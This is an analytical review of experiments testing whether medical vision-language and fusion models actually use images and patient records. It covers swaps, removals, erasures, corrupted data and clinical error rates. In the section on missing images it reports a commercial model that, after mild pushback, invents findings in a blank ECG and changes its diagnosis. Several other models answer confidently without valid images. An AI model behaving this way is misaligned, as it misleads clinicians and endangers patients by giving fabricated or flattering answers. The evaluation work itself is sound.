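| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 | Uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 | Uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | Ignores image |
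| Both text-only models | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | Ignores image |

(Gemma's SSP differs slightly from the gap between its two rates because it declined to answer some questions.)

Lotfinia and colleagues set the rule for the three categories before running the opposite-label swap. A system uses the image if its SSP is positive and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. It ignores the image if neither swap changes any correct answer. Otherwise it is unstable, meaning its answers change but don't follow the label. Each system fell into the same category on another 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a dataset from a different hospital.

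LLaVA-Med-7B received every radiograph and answered "yes" whenever it gave an answer. Mistral-Small-4-119B answered "yes" to 8.4% of the questions about findings. The researchers ran LLaVA-Med in a converted format and Mistral in a compressed version, and did not compare either with a reference implementation, so these results may not hold for the models as released.

Random variation explains little of what the table shows. The dataset happened to contain 88 radiograph-question pairs that each system answered at least twice. The repeated answers agreed for all 88 pairs in every system except Gemma (87) and DeepSeek (84).

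An unchanged answer is weak evidence that a model ignored the image. Lotfinia and colleagues emphasise that the systems in the first category kept about half of their correct answers when the new radiograph had the opposite label. This could reflect heavy reliance on the question, but the RAD-DINO classifier, which takes no text input, also kept 40.5% of its correct answers. It must have misclassified the new images or favoured one answer for certain findings, or else the labels were wrong, which is possible because a program had extracted them from radiology reports. The OFR therefore depends on how well a system interprets radiographs as well as on whether it uses them.

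The rates also vary greatly by finding. The four systems that use the image changed 66.7% to 91.6% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). On atelectasis, three of the four changed only 2.3% to 5.7%. A model can therefore pass the swap test overall and still barely use the image for the finding a hospital cares about.

### A model without images and three radiologists

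MedGemma-27B-text answered 55.3% of the questions correctly without a radiograph, more than two of the VLMs, LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%). It outscored them mainly by answering "yes" to 92.6% of the finding questions. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8% on this set, and 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B on the questions in it that both models answered.

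The 55.3% also overstates the text-only model's performance, because Lotfinia and colleagues excluded unanswered questions. For 251 of the questions about report sentences, the model's output was a request for the image instead of an answer. If those count as wrong, its score drops to 49.8%.

Balanced accuracy is much less misleading. On the 1,976 questions that require the image, the text-only model reached 53.0%, compared with 57.4% for MedGemma-1.5-4B, 61.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 63.4% for Gemma-4-26B, so these three VLMs gained a little from the radiographs.

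Two radiologists read a set of 200 cases, half with the finding and half without. They were right in 86.0% and 82.0% of cases, while the eight systems were right in 50.0% to 73.0%. Image resolution may explain part of the gap, because the radiologists saw each image at 512 by 512 pixels and the systems received it at 224 by 224. Most of the errors made by the systems that use the image were false positives, with a finding reported in 40% to 49% of the cases that had none.

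Such a comparison can easily mislead when every case has the finding, as in a second set of 80 cases. A third radiologist joined the first two, and the majority answer of the three was right in 76.3% of cases. MedGemma-27B-text scored 83.8% without any image, and LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "yes" every time. A vendor that tested only diseased patients could therefore truthfully report that LLaVA-Med outperformed doctors.

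### Covering the finding

Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the boxed region in the 452 questions for which a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding. MedGemma-1.5-4B then changed 33.5% of its correct answers, Gemma-4-26B 29.8% and Qwen3-VL-32B 17.5%. A black rectangle of the same size in a far corner changed only 3.0% to 9.8% of these models' answers, so the content of the box did affect their answers.

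The answers that stayed the same don't show that the models had ignored the finding. Two radiologists changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers when they saw the covered images. Much of the evidence for an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs lies outside any one box, and one of the radiologists rated only 50 of 100 boxes as accurate. The RAD-DINO classifier, which had the highest SSP, changed just 6.3% of its answers. Covering a region therefore tests where a model finds its evidence but doesn't reliably test whether the model uses the image.

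Confidence scores don't reveal this dependence either. Qwen3-VL-32B was on average 82.3% confident in correct answers that changed when the box was covered and 93.5% confident in those that didn't. The other systems that use the image showed the same pattern.

### Taking the image away

The simplest test is to remove the image and measure how accurate the model still is. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested each of seven VLMs this way on the yes-or-no questions from all three medical benchmarks it used. It also replaced the image with a plain black one or with a random medical image from the same benchmark.

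| Input | Accuracy | Average confidence | Same answer as with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 76.2% | 87.1% | n/a |
| No image | 54.4% | 79.0% | 60.4% |
| Black image | 54.0% | 79.4% | 57.3% |
| Random image | 56.0% | 90.1% | 61.9% |

Without the image, accuracy fell to just above half, so on average the image mattered a great deal. Wu and colleagues stress that about 60% of the answers stayed the same, but only about 10 points of that agreement need explaining. The models answered "yes" to 48.7% of questions with the image and 49.6% without it, and two unrelated sets of answers with those rates would agree on about 50% of questions.

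Worse, the models were more confident with a random image than with the correct one, even though they were 20 points less accurate. A user who relied on the confidence score would have had no warning that the image belonged to another case.

Wu and colleagues did not match the random images by label, so some of the unchanged answers were probably correct for the new image. For example, if a question about a lung tumour comes with a brain scan, "no" is a defensible answer. Lotfinia and colleagues avoid this problem by using label-matched swaps.

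They also show why removal tests are hard to interpret. When they replaced every radiograph with the same picture of random noise, or with a photograph of a cat, the three VLMs that use the image answered "no" to every finding question they answered, so they kept only the correct answers that had been "no", 25.1% to 41.3% of the total. With no image at all, Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers, because it then answered "yes" to about 30% of the questions. The share of correct answers a model keeps depends on the model's default answer and how often that answer is correct in the dataset, so it doesn't measure how the model treats a real radiograph.

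On multiple-choice questions, how much accuracy a model loses without the images depends on the benchmark. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from two sets of diagnostic quizzes in *The Illusion of Readiness*. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* quizzes and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* quizzes. Many of these questions include enough patient history to reveal the answer, so a high text-only score on them is not evidence of a flaw in the model.

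The researchers then selected 175 questions from the first set that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 37.7% on these without the image and 66.3% with it. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's text-only score fell to exactly 20%. The model had apparently relied on the original set of options, either because it had seen the published quiz before or because some diagnoses are more likely to be correct when they appear alongside certain others. A patient record has no list of options, so this shortcut would not be available in a hospital.

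GPT-4o, an older model, scored 3.4% on the same questions without images because it usually refused to answer. Refusing was the right response, but it lowered the model's accuracy score.

In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. These scores suggest that both models followed the new image in about half of the cases, because a model that ignored it would have kept its old answer and scored close to zero. Gu and colleagues instead take the drop as a sign that the models had learned shallow links between images and answers, but the scores support this less well. They acknowledge that some of the new images may also have been harder to read.

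### Erasing the finding

A swap changes the whole image, including the patient's build, any tubes or implants, and the exposure. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, made a narrower change, using software to replace polyps, tumours and other lesions with plausible tissue. He then put the same question to nine of the most advanced commercial VLMs of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models still reported the finding in 41.1% to 61.6% of the 219 edited images. For the 83 colonoscopy polyps in this set, the models together reported 96% as present before erasure and 45% after.

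A count of false reports can't rank models by itself. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older open model, reported only 5.5% of the erased lesions, far fewer than any of the nine. But it denied almost everything, and answered correctly for only 14.4% of the images in which the lesion was intact. Gurram therefore made a control for every erasure by filling a patch of the same shape, with the same tool, elsewhere in the image and leaving the lesion alone. He subtracts one rate from the other:

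evidence sensitivity gap = (share of erased images where the model denies the finding or refers the case) − (the same share for control images)

A model scores zero if it always denies the finding or reacts equally to every edit. The nine commercial models scored between 0.27 and 0.47, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.15.

The control has to match the erasure because a model may detect the editing instead of the missing lesion. Gurram showed this by training a small model on erased images without the controls. The model learned to report the finding as absent whenever an image showed signs of editing. When he edited a different part of the image with a tool not used on the training images, the model reported 43.2% of the lesions that were still there as absent. Adding the control images to the training data cut this to between 16% and 23%.

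Gurram attributes many of the false reports to the question, which names a finding and so suggests that it is present. His results suggest that there is also another cause, because the wording alone should produce similar rates on erased images and on images of healthy patients. On the healthy images, the nine models reported a finding in only 9.0% to 30.9% of cases, and each model's rate was 25 to 34 percentage points lower than its rate on erased images. Differences in the mix of image types may explain some of this gap, but the erased images probably also contained something that looked like disease, such as swelling around a tumour or an odd texture in the filled patch.

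Physicians have to look at erased images for this reason. Gurram showed 128 images to two trainee doctors without telling them which ones he had edited. They could not tell edited images from unedited ones, but they still reported the finding in 35 of 64 readings of erased images (54.7%). They also reported findings that were not there in healthy images, though less often (23 of 64 readings, or 36%, summed across types). Automatically labeling the finding "absent" is therefore unsafe for many erased images.

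Colonoscopy was the one image type in which erasure seemed to work. The trainees reported a finding in 3 of 12 readings of erased images and 2 of 12 readings of healthy ones. The 45% figure is therefore the most trustworthy of Gurram's results for the commercial models, but the check covered only six of the 83 erased images and relied on two doctors with a year's experience each. Across all image types, the trainees agreed that the finding was gone in only ten images, and the commercial models still reported it in 26% of those cases (95% confidence interval 10% to 42%).

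### Noticing the missing image and answering anyway

A model that recognised a blank or unrelated image could refuse to answer. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) tested whether an unnamed leading commercial VLM does this. They used 60 questions from the Italian state examination for physicians, each with a clinical description and a supposedly necessary image. They asked each question with the real image and with a white rectangle of the same size, and their instructions allowed the model to abstain.

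In ten earlier runs with the real image and ten without it, the model had answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly every time. Removing the image changed the answer from right to wrong on only four questions. The description evidently contained enough information for the diagnosis in most cases, or else the model had memorised the published examination.

In 35 of the 60 cases with the white rectangle, the model's response included a warning that the image was missing or unusable. In 29 of those 35, it still gave a diagnosis. A clinician who read the full response would see the warning, but software that extracted only the diagnosis would discard the warning.

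The model also stopped refusing under mild pressure. In one case it correctly reported that the electrocardiogram was blank. When the researchers asked whether it was sure, it described an irregular heart rhythm in the blank image and gave a new diagnosis. Two turns later it said that the image seemed empty, then gave yet another answer.

Felizzi and colleagues found that challenging the model's answers did not separate diagnoses based on the image from guesses. They had hoped it would, since a model might change image-based diagnoses less often. When asked "Are you sure?", the model changed 62.5% of its answers with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one. When told that three specialists disagreed, it changed 94.4% and 98.1%, respectively.

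As a control, the researchers also ran the first turn twice with identical inputs at a temperature of 0. The diagnosis or refusal differed between runs in 3 of 60 cases (5%) with the real image and 5 of 60 (8%) with the blank one. The open models that Lotfinia and colleagues ran on their own hardware varied much less. As in the autism-screening study, a temperature of 0 did not eliminate chance reversals in a commercial model.

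Other models differ widely in how they handle an unrelated image. In the experiment by Lotfinia and colleagues, Gemma-4-26B refused to answer 100% of finding questions when it had no image, 86% when it had the cat photograph, and 45% when it had random noise. Whenever Qwen3-VL-32B or MedGemma-1.5-4B answered a finding question about the cat photograph, the answer was "no". To a doctor asking whether a patient had pneumonia, that would look like a normal result. A model that refuses to answer when given one kind of invalid image input may still answer when given another, so each kind needs its own test.

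### Training models to depend on the image

Several groups have tried to correct these failures through training. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) presented CORAL, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with hard negatives, images that look very similar to the original but have a different correct answer. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a further 0.5 if its answer changed when the hard negative replaced the original.

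On 400 questions from four benchmarks, CORAL raised accuracy from 56.5% to 63.3%. The gain is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 12.5 points, but three of the four benchmarks had also supplied training data. It is also doubtful that the gain came from better use of the image:

| Measure | Original model | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the real image | 56.5% | 63.3% |
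| Accuracy with the image cut up and shuffled | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| Accuracy with no image | 34.5% | 50.8% |
| Same answer after shuffling | 51.8% | 69.8% |

CORAL improved more without the image than with it, although the original model may have scored low without an image partly because it declined to answer. The result in the last row is harder to explain. When the researchers cut the image into small squares and shuffled them, CORAL gave the same answer in about 70% of cases, compared with 52% for the original model. Zafar and colleagues call this result unfavourable. They base their case for CORAL partly on a fall from 14.0% to 6.0% in the share of questions that the model gets wrong with the real image but right with the shuffled one.

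The reward may be part of the problem because it favours any change of answer, even one that doesn't fit the new image. The hard negatives also come from a pool in which each image has its own question, so a different recorded answer doesn't guarantee that the answer to the original question should change. Some pairs have a similarity score of 1.00, which suggests that they may be the same image with two different questions. If so, the reward would favour giving different answers to the same question about the same image.

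Gurram added CORAL's training signal to his own model, but the model got no better at telling erased lesions from intact ones. It could already tell the swapped images apart so easily that the added signal hardly affected its training. This was one training run on validation data, so it is weak evidence against the method in general, but it supports his argument that replacing the whole image makes the training task too easy.

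Training on erased images and their matched controls worked better. Gurram's model, MedScope-4B, has only 4 billion parameters, yet it reported only 9.6% of erased lesions as present and scored 0.76 on the evidence sensitivity gap. It answered correctly for 84.9% of the images with intact lesions, about as often as the commercial models. It also asked for clarification on all 170 images that Gurram had degraded or replaced with a different kind of scan, though it had trained on similar examples. On a new set of chest radiographs, however, it missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax, a dangerous condition, and its scores on erased lesions had not revealed this failure. The first stage of training had included only four images with pneumothorax, and the model had mostly learned to answer "no" to questions about it. A retrained version found 53 of 100 cases in new patients.

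Gurram also tested 12 changes to the training or the system and 270 rules for deciding when to answer, deny or refer a case. Some reduced false reports, but none reliably improved the separation between erased and intact lesions. Mathematically, a decision rule that uses only a model's outputs can't separate the two kinds of image better than those outputs already do. If the outputs are identical for an erased polyp and a real one, a rule strict enough to deny the first also denies the second. Prompts did not help the commercial models much either. In a smaller test, three of them still reported 36.8% to 66.2% of erased lesions across six set-ups, including one that asked them to be cautious.

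Wu and colleagues used image removal to flag answers that were likely to be wrong, without changing the models. Their method, Counterfactual Answer Sensitivity, measures how the probability a model gives its answer changes when the image is removed, replaced with a black one, blurred or given added noise. A small statistical model combines these comparisons into a risk score, which is higher if the answer is just as probable without the image. The score ranked a random wrong answer as riskier than a random correct one 73.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the best other method. If users tolerated errors in up to 10% of the answers they accepted, they could accept about half of all answers.

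A person would then have to check the other half. The method also needs labelled cases for training and access to answer probabilities. Wu and colleagues trained and tested it on questions from the same benchmarks. When a model also has the full patient record, the method's basic assumption would often be wrong, because an answer that stays probable without the image may rest on a laboratory result that settles the diagnosis.

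### Swaps with a record attached

Most of these experiments gave the model only an image and a question. The examination questions used by Gu and colleagues and by Felizzi and colleagues include a short history, but none of the experiments supplied a full patient record. This may make the results too favourable, because a record gives the model a source of information that competes with the image. In the text-swap experiment by Restrepo and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 could interpret the radiographs to some extent on their own but made almost no use of them when text was present.

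An auditor could test this by repeating the two swaps with the patient's record in the prompt and comparing the SSP with and without the record. A large drop when the record is added would mean that the model was using it in place of the image. Because every swap pairs the record with another patient's image, the question would have to be about what the image shows, such as fluid around the lungs, and not about the patient's diagnosis.

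## Experiments with missing, corrupted or altered structured data

Fusion models take laboratory values, vital signs and codes as numbers in fixed positions, and usually return the probability of an outcome such as death in intensive care. Both the image and the record are legitimate evidence for such an outcome, so a score that mainly reflects the record isn't necessarily wrong. An auditor can measure how much each input contributes to the score and what happens when an input is missing, corrupted or altered.

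### How a model comes to lean on one input

Joint fusion trains the image network and the record network together to reduce one shared error. The record is often easier to learn from, because a few numbers such as age and blood pressure already separate many patients who die from those who survive. Once the record network has learned to use these numbers, little error remains, so training barely changes the image network. *MIND* (Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout, 2025) cites earlier research which found that joint networks rely mainly on the input that is fastest to learn from and underuse the other.

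Their remedy is to give each network its own prediction and its own error:

total error = error of the combined prediction + error of the image-only prediction + error of the record-only prediction

The image network then has to learn to predict the outcome no matter how good the record is. The model also returns three predictions for each patient, so an auditor can see when the predictions from the image and the record differ.

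An image may contribute little to a joint model's prediction because training neglected it or because it contains little information about the outcome. Training a separate model on images alone can help distinguish the two. If the separate model clearly outperforms the image network inside the joint model, the joint training missed information in the images. The separate model may have an unfair advantage, though, because it can learn from more data. For predicting death in hospital, Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout had 4,885 training cases with both inputs, but 124,671 radiographs for training image models.

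### Removing an input to measure its contribution

The usual measure is a subtraction:

contribution of the image = score with both inputs − score with the record alone

*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) reports the AUC of two fusion models in each condition:

| Model | Record alone | Radiograph alone | Both | Contribution of the radiograph |
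|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFuse | 0.760 | 0.615 | 0.819 | 0.059 |
| MedCertAIn | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.835 | 0.010 |

The radiograph alone is about equally informative in both models, but it contributes six times as much to MedFuse, which extracts less information from the record. A developer can therefore make images look valuable by comparing the combined model with a weak record model.

Removing an input also understates its value if another input contains the same information. In *Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout* (2025), a cancer model that used CT scans and tabular data barely outperformed one that used the table alone. The table included measurements of size and shape. If these measurements came from the scans, the table already contained much of what the images could add.

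The result also depends on how the researchers remove the input. Training a new model without the input measures how much information it adds, while removing it from a trained model measures how much that model depends on it. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach with a model built for auditing. The model combines structured data, clinical notes and chest radiographs through ten routes. Three routes use a single input, six use one input to reinterpret another, and one uses all three inputs. An auditor can read the weight the model gives each route for each patient and diagnosis. When an input is missing, the model switches off every route that needs it and rescales the other weights.

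With all three inputs, the AUC for predicting death in intensive care was 0.80. It fell to 0.74 without the radiograph and 0.70 without the notes, but only to 0.76 without either. If the first two drops came only from lost information, removing both inputs should have lowered the AUC by at least 0.10, not 0.04. The model had trained only on patients with all three inputs, so part of each drop probably came from the unfamiliar combination of inputs. The simulated gaps also differ from clinical ones because the researchers removed the same input from every patient.

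The most striking drop was for acute cerebrovascular disease, mainly stroke. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are right, was 0.61 with all inputs, 0.60 without the radiograph and 0.12 without the notes. Hooman and colleagues suspect that the model relied on a shortcut in the notes. They may be right, but a model that used the records properly would also depend on the notes, because a chest radiograph can't show a stroke and vital signs rarely identify one. An auditor can use the drop to decide which input to inspect, but then has to read the notes to find out whether they contain evidence of a stroke or just the diagnosis. F1 also depends on a cut-off, so it can fall sharply when every patient's score falls, even if the model still ranks patients well.

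### Whether images improve predictions from records

Published comparisons mostly favour using both images and records. In *Fusion is not one-size-fits-all* (2026), adding CT scans to records generally improved predictions of cardiac events and of death from pulmonary embolism, with statistically significant gains in several settings. But many of these comparisons come from developers of fusion methods, who have a reason to look for gains. *MedMod* (Elsharief, Shurrab and colleagues, 2025) and *When Does Multimodal Learning Help in Healthcare?* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offer benchmarks that pair records with chest radiographs, which other researchers can use to check such claims.

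A prospective test is more realistic because the model makes its predictions before anyone knows the outcome. In *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction*, Lu and Nemati (2026) ran such a test in two intensive care units, where the model predicted which patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Adding chest radiographs raised the AUC from 0.752 to 0.860, but at the cut-offs they had chosen, sensitivity fell from 0.739 to 0.391 while specificity rose from 0.368 to 0.831.

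These rates match a test set of 23 samples from patients who went on to need a ventilator and 166 from patients who didn't. If so, the record-only model caught 17 of the 23 with 105 false alarms, and the combined model caught 9 with 28 false alarms. Lu and Nemati had set the cut-offs to catch about 60% of cases, but the record-only model caught more than that and the combined model caught fewer. A hospital that read only the AUC would not expect the combined model, which had the better AUC, to miss more than half of the cases.

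The evidence that the radiographs caused the gain is also weak. The study lists only 14 ventilated patient encounters. The researchers retrained the record network when they added the images, so some of the gain may come from the retraining. They excluded samples without a matching radiograph, so the result covers only patients whose doctors had ordered one.

Comparing a model's performance with and without the patient record is misleading if the record contains the label the model is supposed to predict. *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design* (2026) tested models on 15,000 chest examinations, using labels that a program had extracted from the radiology reports. The average AUC was 0.694 for two images, 0.749 for the stated reason for the examination and 0.780 for both together. It was 0.979 for the report text alone and stayed above 0.973 after the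 researchers masked words that revealed the label.

*CheXFuse* (Raju, Siddappa and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that takes radiographs and their reports as input. When the researchers masked diagnostic words in the reports, the model's accuracy fell only from 95.73% to 95.58%. They consider this promising, but the masked reports may still have revealed the label. A fair test uses only record data that existed before anyone interpreted the scan.

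### Data missing at random and data missing for a reason

Patient records are often incomplete. *MoE-Health* (2025) found that only 37.4% of admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public hospital database, had every type of input the study used. In *Cross-Modal Alignment via Variational Copula Modelling* (2025), 5,931 of 25,071 intensive care stays (24%) had a matching chest radiograph. Researchers who keep only complete cases therefore test their models on an unusual minority of patients.

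Statisticians classify missing data by cause. Data are missing completely at random if the gap has nothing to do with the patient, such as when a computer fault deletes one result in ten. They are missing at random if the gap depends only on other recorded facts, such as when doctors order a test more often for patients over 70. They are missing not at random if the gap depends on something unrecorded, such as the missing value itself or a nurse's impression that the patient looks ill.

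When doctors order a test mainly for sick patients, the presence of a result predicts the outcome, whatever the result is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients died, and doctors had measured blood lactate, a marker of poor circulation, in 80 of those 100 and in 90 of the 900 survivors. Of the 170 patients with a result, 47% died, compared with 2.4% of those without one. A model could reach an AUC of 0.85 from whether the lactate field is filled in alone.

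Now suppose the hospital adds lactate to its routine admission tests. Every patient then has a result, so having one no longer predicts anything, and the AUC of a model that relied on it falls to 0.50. The model would also treat everyone as high-risk, although the patients and their lactate values haven't changed.

Deleting data at random doesn't reveal whether a model relies on which tests were ordered. If an auditor deletes half of the lactate results, leaving 40 patients who died and 45 survivors with one, the death rate among patients with a result is still 47%. The auditor can instead change the ordering pattern, for example by testing the model on patients from before and after a change in ordering policy, or can keep the pattern of filled-in fields and shuffle the values among patients. If the predictions stay as accurate after shuffling, the model is using the pattern but not the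 values, or using neither.

### Randomly removed inputs

In *GLR-MM*, Sharma, Maheshwari and Manali (2026) simulated missing inputs and reconstructed them. Their model predicts death in hospital from five inputs covering the first 24 hours in intensive care: diagnoses, notes, laboratory text, a chest radiograph, and a table of measurements. If one is missing, the model estimates its encoding once from the patient's other inputs and once from similar patients who have that input, then blends the two estimates. The researchers removed each input at random with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%, always leaving at least one.

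The losses were small. The version trained with 10% of inputs missing had an AUC of 0.861 on complete data and 0.854 with half the inputs missing. Its AUPRC fell more, from 0.536 to 0.480. AUPRC averages, over all cut-offs, the share of flagged patients who die, so it is more sensitive than AUC to false alarms when deaths are rare. MUSE, an existing method without this kind of reconstruction, did better with 10% or 30% of inputs missing and worse with 50%.

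The scoring method makes these losses look smaller than they would be in a hospital. For each patient, Sharma and colleagues drew ten different patterns of missing inputs, averaged the ten predictions and scored the average. With half of the inputs missing, a given input has a 99.9% chance of appearing in at least one of the ten patterns, so the average draws on nearly everything in the patient's record, whereas a real patient has only one pattern of gaps. They acknowledge that random removal doesn't reproduce gaps caused by severity, workflow or clinicians' decisions. They also didn't test whether the reconstructions are clinically accurate, which matters because part of a patient's score may come from other people's scans.

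### Corrupted inputs

A missing input is easy to detect, but a corrupted one looks like any other until the model recognises the fault. Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, built a model that tries to judge how far to trust each input. Every input supplies an estimate and a precision, which says how certain the estimate is. The model also gives the input a reliability weight between 0 and 1:

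combined estimate = sum of (reliability × precision × estimate) ÷ (1 + sum of (reliability × precision))

Suppose a model starts from a weak assumption, with a precision of 1, that the quantity is zero. The image gives an estimate of 2 and the record gives −1, each with a precision of 4, and the model weights each estimate by its precision times its reliability. If both have a reliability of 1, the combined estimate is (8 − 4) ÷ (1 + 4 + 4), or 0.44. If the record's reliability drops to 0.25, the combined estimate moves towards the image's, to (8 − 1) ÷ (1 + 4 + 1), or 1.17. If the record is missing, the model leaves it out, which gives 8 ÷ (1 + 4), or 1.6.

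The researchers removed every possible combination of inputs. To predict death within 48 hours, the model used structured data, vital-sign series, radiographs and text. Its AUC was 0.869 with all four inputs and averaged 0.843 with three, 0.805 with two and 0.743 with one. These drops are much larger than those in GLR-MM, although the data and the task also differ.

In a second task, the model detected an enlarged heart from a radiograph, an electrocardiogram (ECG) and 50 laboratory values. The researchers blurred the radiograph, added noise to the ECG or replaced the laboratory values with random numbers, each at three levels of severity. The AUC on intact data was 0.758.

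| Input | AUC without it | AUC after severe corruption | Reliability weight, intact → severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiograph | 0.685 | 0.757 | 0.55 → 0.57 |
| ECG | 0.728 | 0.745 | 0.45 → 0.51 |
| Laboratory values | 0.766 | 0.769 | 0.37 → 0.11 |

The model gave little weight to the random laboratory values, but it gave the ECG more weight when the noise was severe. Palo and colleagues conclude that the weight is not a dependable measure of data quality. An auditor who can see such weights still has to test whether they fall when the data are bad.

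The laboratory result is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. The model did no worse with random values, or with none, than with real ones, so it gained almost nothing from them in this task. The corruption left intact the fields that record which tests were done, so the model could still use any signal from ordering habits. Blurring the radiograph also had little effect, perhaps because the outline of the heart was still visible. In the mortality task, corrupting the structured data or the vital signs did much more harm than corrupting the radiograph or the text.

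Fifty random numbers don't resemble a clinical error. A more realistic test would insert another patient's results, an outdated value or a value in the wrong unit. It would also count harmful changes in the model's predictions, which may not show up in the AUC.

### Changing one value in a known direction

Removing or corrupting a value shows whether it affects the prediction, but not whether the model uses it correctly. For many vital signs, a change should move the prediction in a known direction, so an auditor can change one and check which way the prediction moves. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,001 intensive care admission notes. Each change altered a single demographic detail (age, gender or ethnicity) or one of six vital signs, which produced 166,731 variants. Eight language models then predicted each patient's risk of death and length of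 stay.

The researchers used clinical guidelines to divide each vital sign into ranges. A heart rate of 51 to 90 is normal, 91 to 110 is high and anything above that is very high. The predicted risk and length of stay should rise when a change moves the value further from normal and fall when it moves the value closer. For example, raising the heart rate from 89 to 120 should increase the predicted risk of death. Age, gender and ethnicity had no such scale, so the researchers measured only how much the predictions changed when these were altered.

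With full notes, the predicted risk of death moved in the expected direction in 67.1% of cases on average, compared with about 50% by chance. With short notes listing only demographic details and vital signs, the figure was 87.9%. The predicted outcome itself changed in 4.4% of the full notes and 21.9% of the short ones. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the other information in a full note dilutes the effect of the vital signs. A full note may also contradict the altered values, for example by still describing a racing pulse after the researchers have changed the number to normal.

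Accuracy alone does not reveal such behaviour. On the short notes, GPT-OSS-120B predicted mortality with 93% accuracy. Since 7% of the patients died, predicting that everyone survives would achieve the same score. The model's risk estimates still moved in the expected direction in 82.4% of cases.

Some of the expected directions are debatable. The scale treats very high and very low values as equally severe, so raising systolic blood pressure from 85 to 145 counts as a deterioration. Many doctors would worry more about an intensive care patient at 85 than at 145. Changing one number at a time can also create impossible readings, such as a systolic pressure below the diastolic.

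DeVisE tests text models, so it can't show how a changed value interacts with an image. A version for images and records would keep the scan fixed, change one value and check that the diagnosis moves in the expected direction while the description of the scan stays the same. Clinicians would need to decide the expected direction for each combination of scan and value, because a raised white cell count matters more when the scan shows a shadow in the lung than when it shows a broken wrist. Auditors would also have to update any text that repeats the old value, and include cases where the scan alone is enough to make the diagnosis and the value should barely matter.

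### What each design lets an auditor measure

A fusion model suits this kind of testing because it returns a number, so an auditor can change a potassium value slightly and measure the change in log-odds. A VLM that answers in words may show no change until the answer flips. Fusion models also usually give the same output for the same input, so the auditor needs fewer repeat controls. Training is less repeatable. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, one comparison model's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.16 across five training runs. An auditor therefore has to test the exact version the hospital will use and test it again after retraining.

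An auditor can ask a VLM what the scan shows, then what the patient has, and see which answer the record changed. The VLM can also report that the record and the scan don't match. A fusion model that returns only a risk score can't answer separate questions or report a mismatch, although separate outputs for each input, as in MIND, would at least reveal a disagreement. The drawback of a VLM is that removing a field also changes the wording of the prompt.

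More flexible fusion models lose some of their advantage. *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of models that answer questions about medical images, found that attention-based fusion, in which the model learns which parts of each input to combine, mixes the inputs more thoroughly and makes the source of a failure harder to locate. Accuracy fell most when changes affected both inputs together, so testing the image and the record separately can miss the worst cases.

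## Evidence from clinical records, human readers and systems in use

The experiments so far planted faults on purpose, so their flip rates describe what happens once a fault is present. How many patients a fault affects also depends on how often it occurs:

extra wrong answers = cases the model would have got right × share of cases with the fault × harmful flip rate

The share of cases with the fault has to come from hospitals.

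### How often images and records go wrong

The best error counts are for wrong-patient errors. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* cites a retrospective study of radiology examinations at a large academic hospital. It also describes a system at the researchers' hospital that photographs the patient with each portable X-ray, so the radiologist can see whose radiograph it is. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* describes a software tool that tracked data errors in treatment plans at a radiotherapy clinic.

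ArteraAI Breast is software that estimates the risk that breast cancer will spread. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in 2026, and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists the missing fields in the patient data used to validate the software.

| Setting | Fault | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic hospital, 3.5 years | Wrong patient | At least 67 in 1.7 million examinations | At least 0.004% |
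| Hospital with patient photographs | Wrong patient | 2 in about 8,000 portable radiographs | 0.025% |
| Radiotherapy clinic, 2016 | Wrong patient identification entered | 35 in about 3,400 plans | 1.0% |
| Radiotherapy clinic, 2016 | Image slice missing | 16 in about 3,400 plans | 0.5% |
| Radiotherapy clinic, 2016 | Wrong DICOM header field | 7 in about 3,400 plans | 0.2% |
| Three US sites, breast cancers diagnosed 2006–2019 | Tumour grade missing | 199 of 1,271 patients | 16% |

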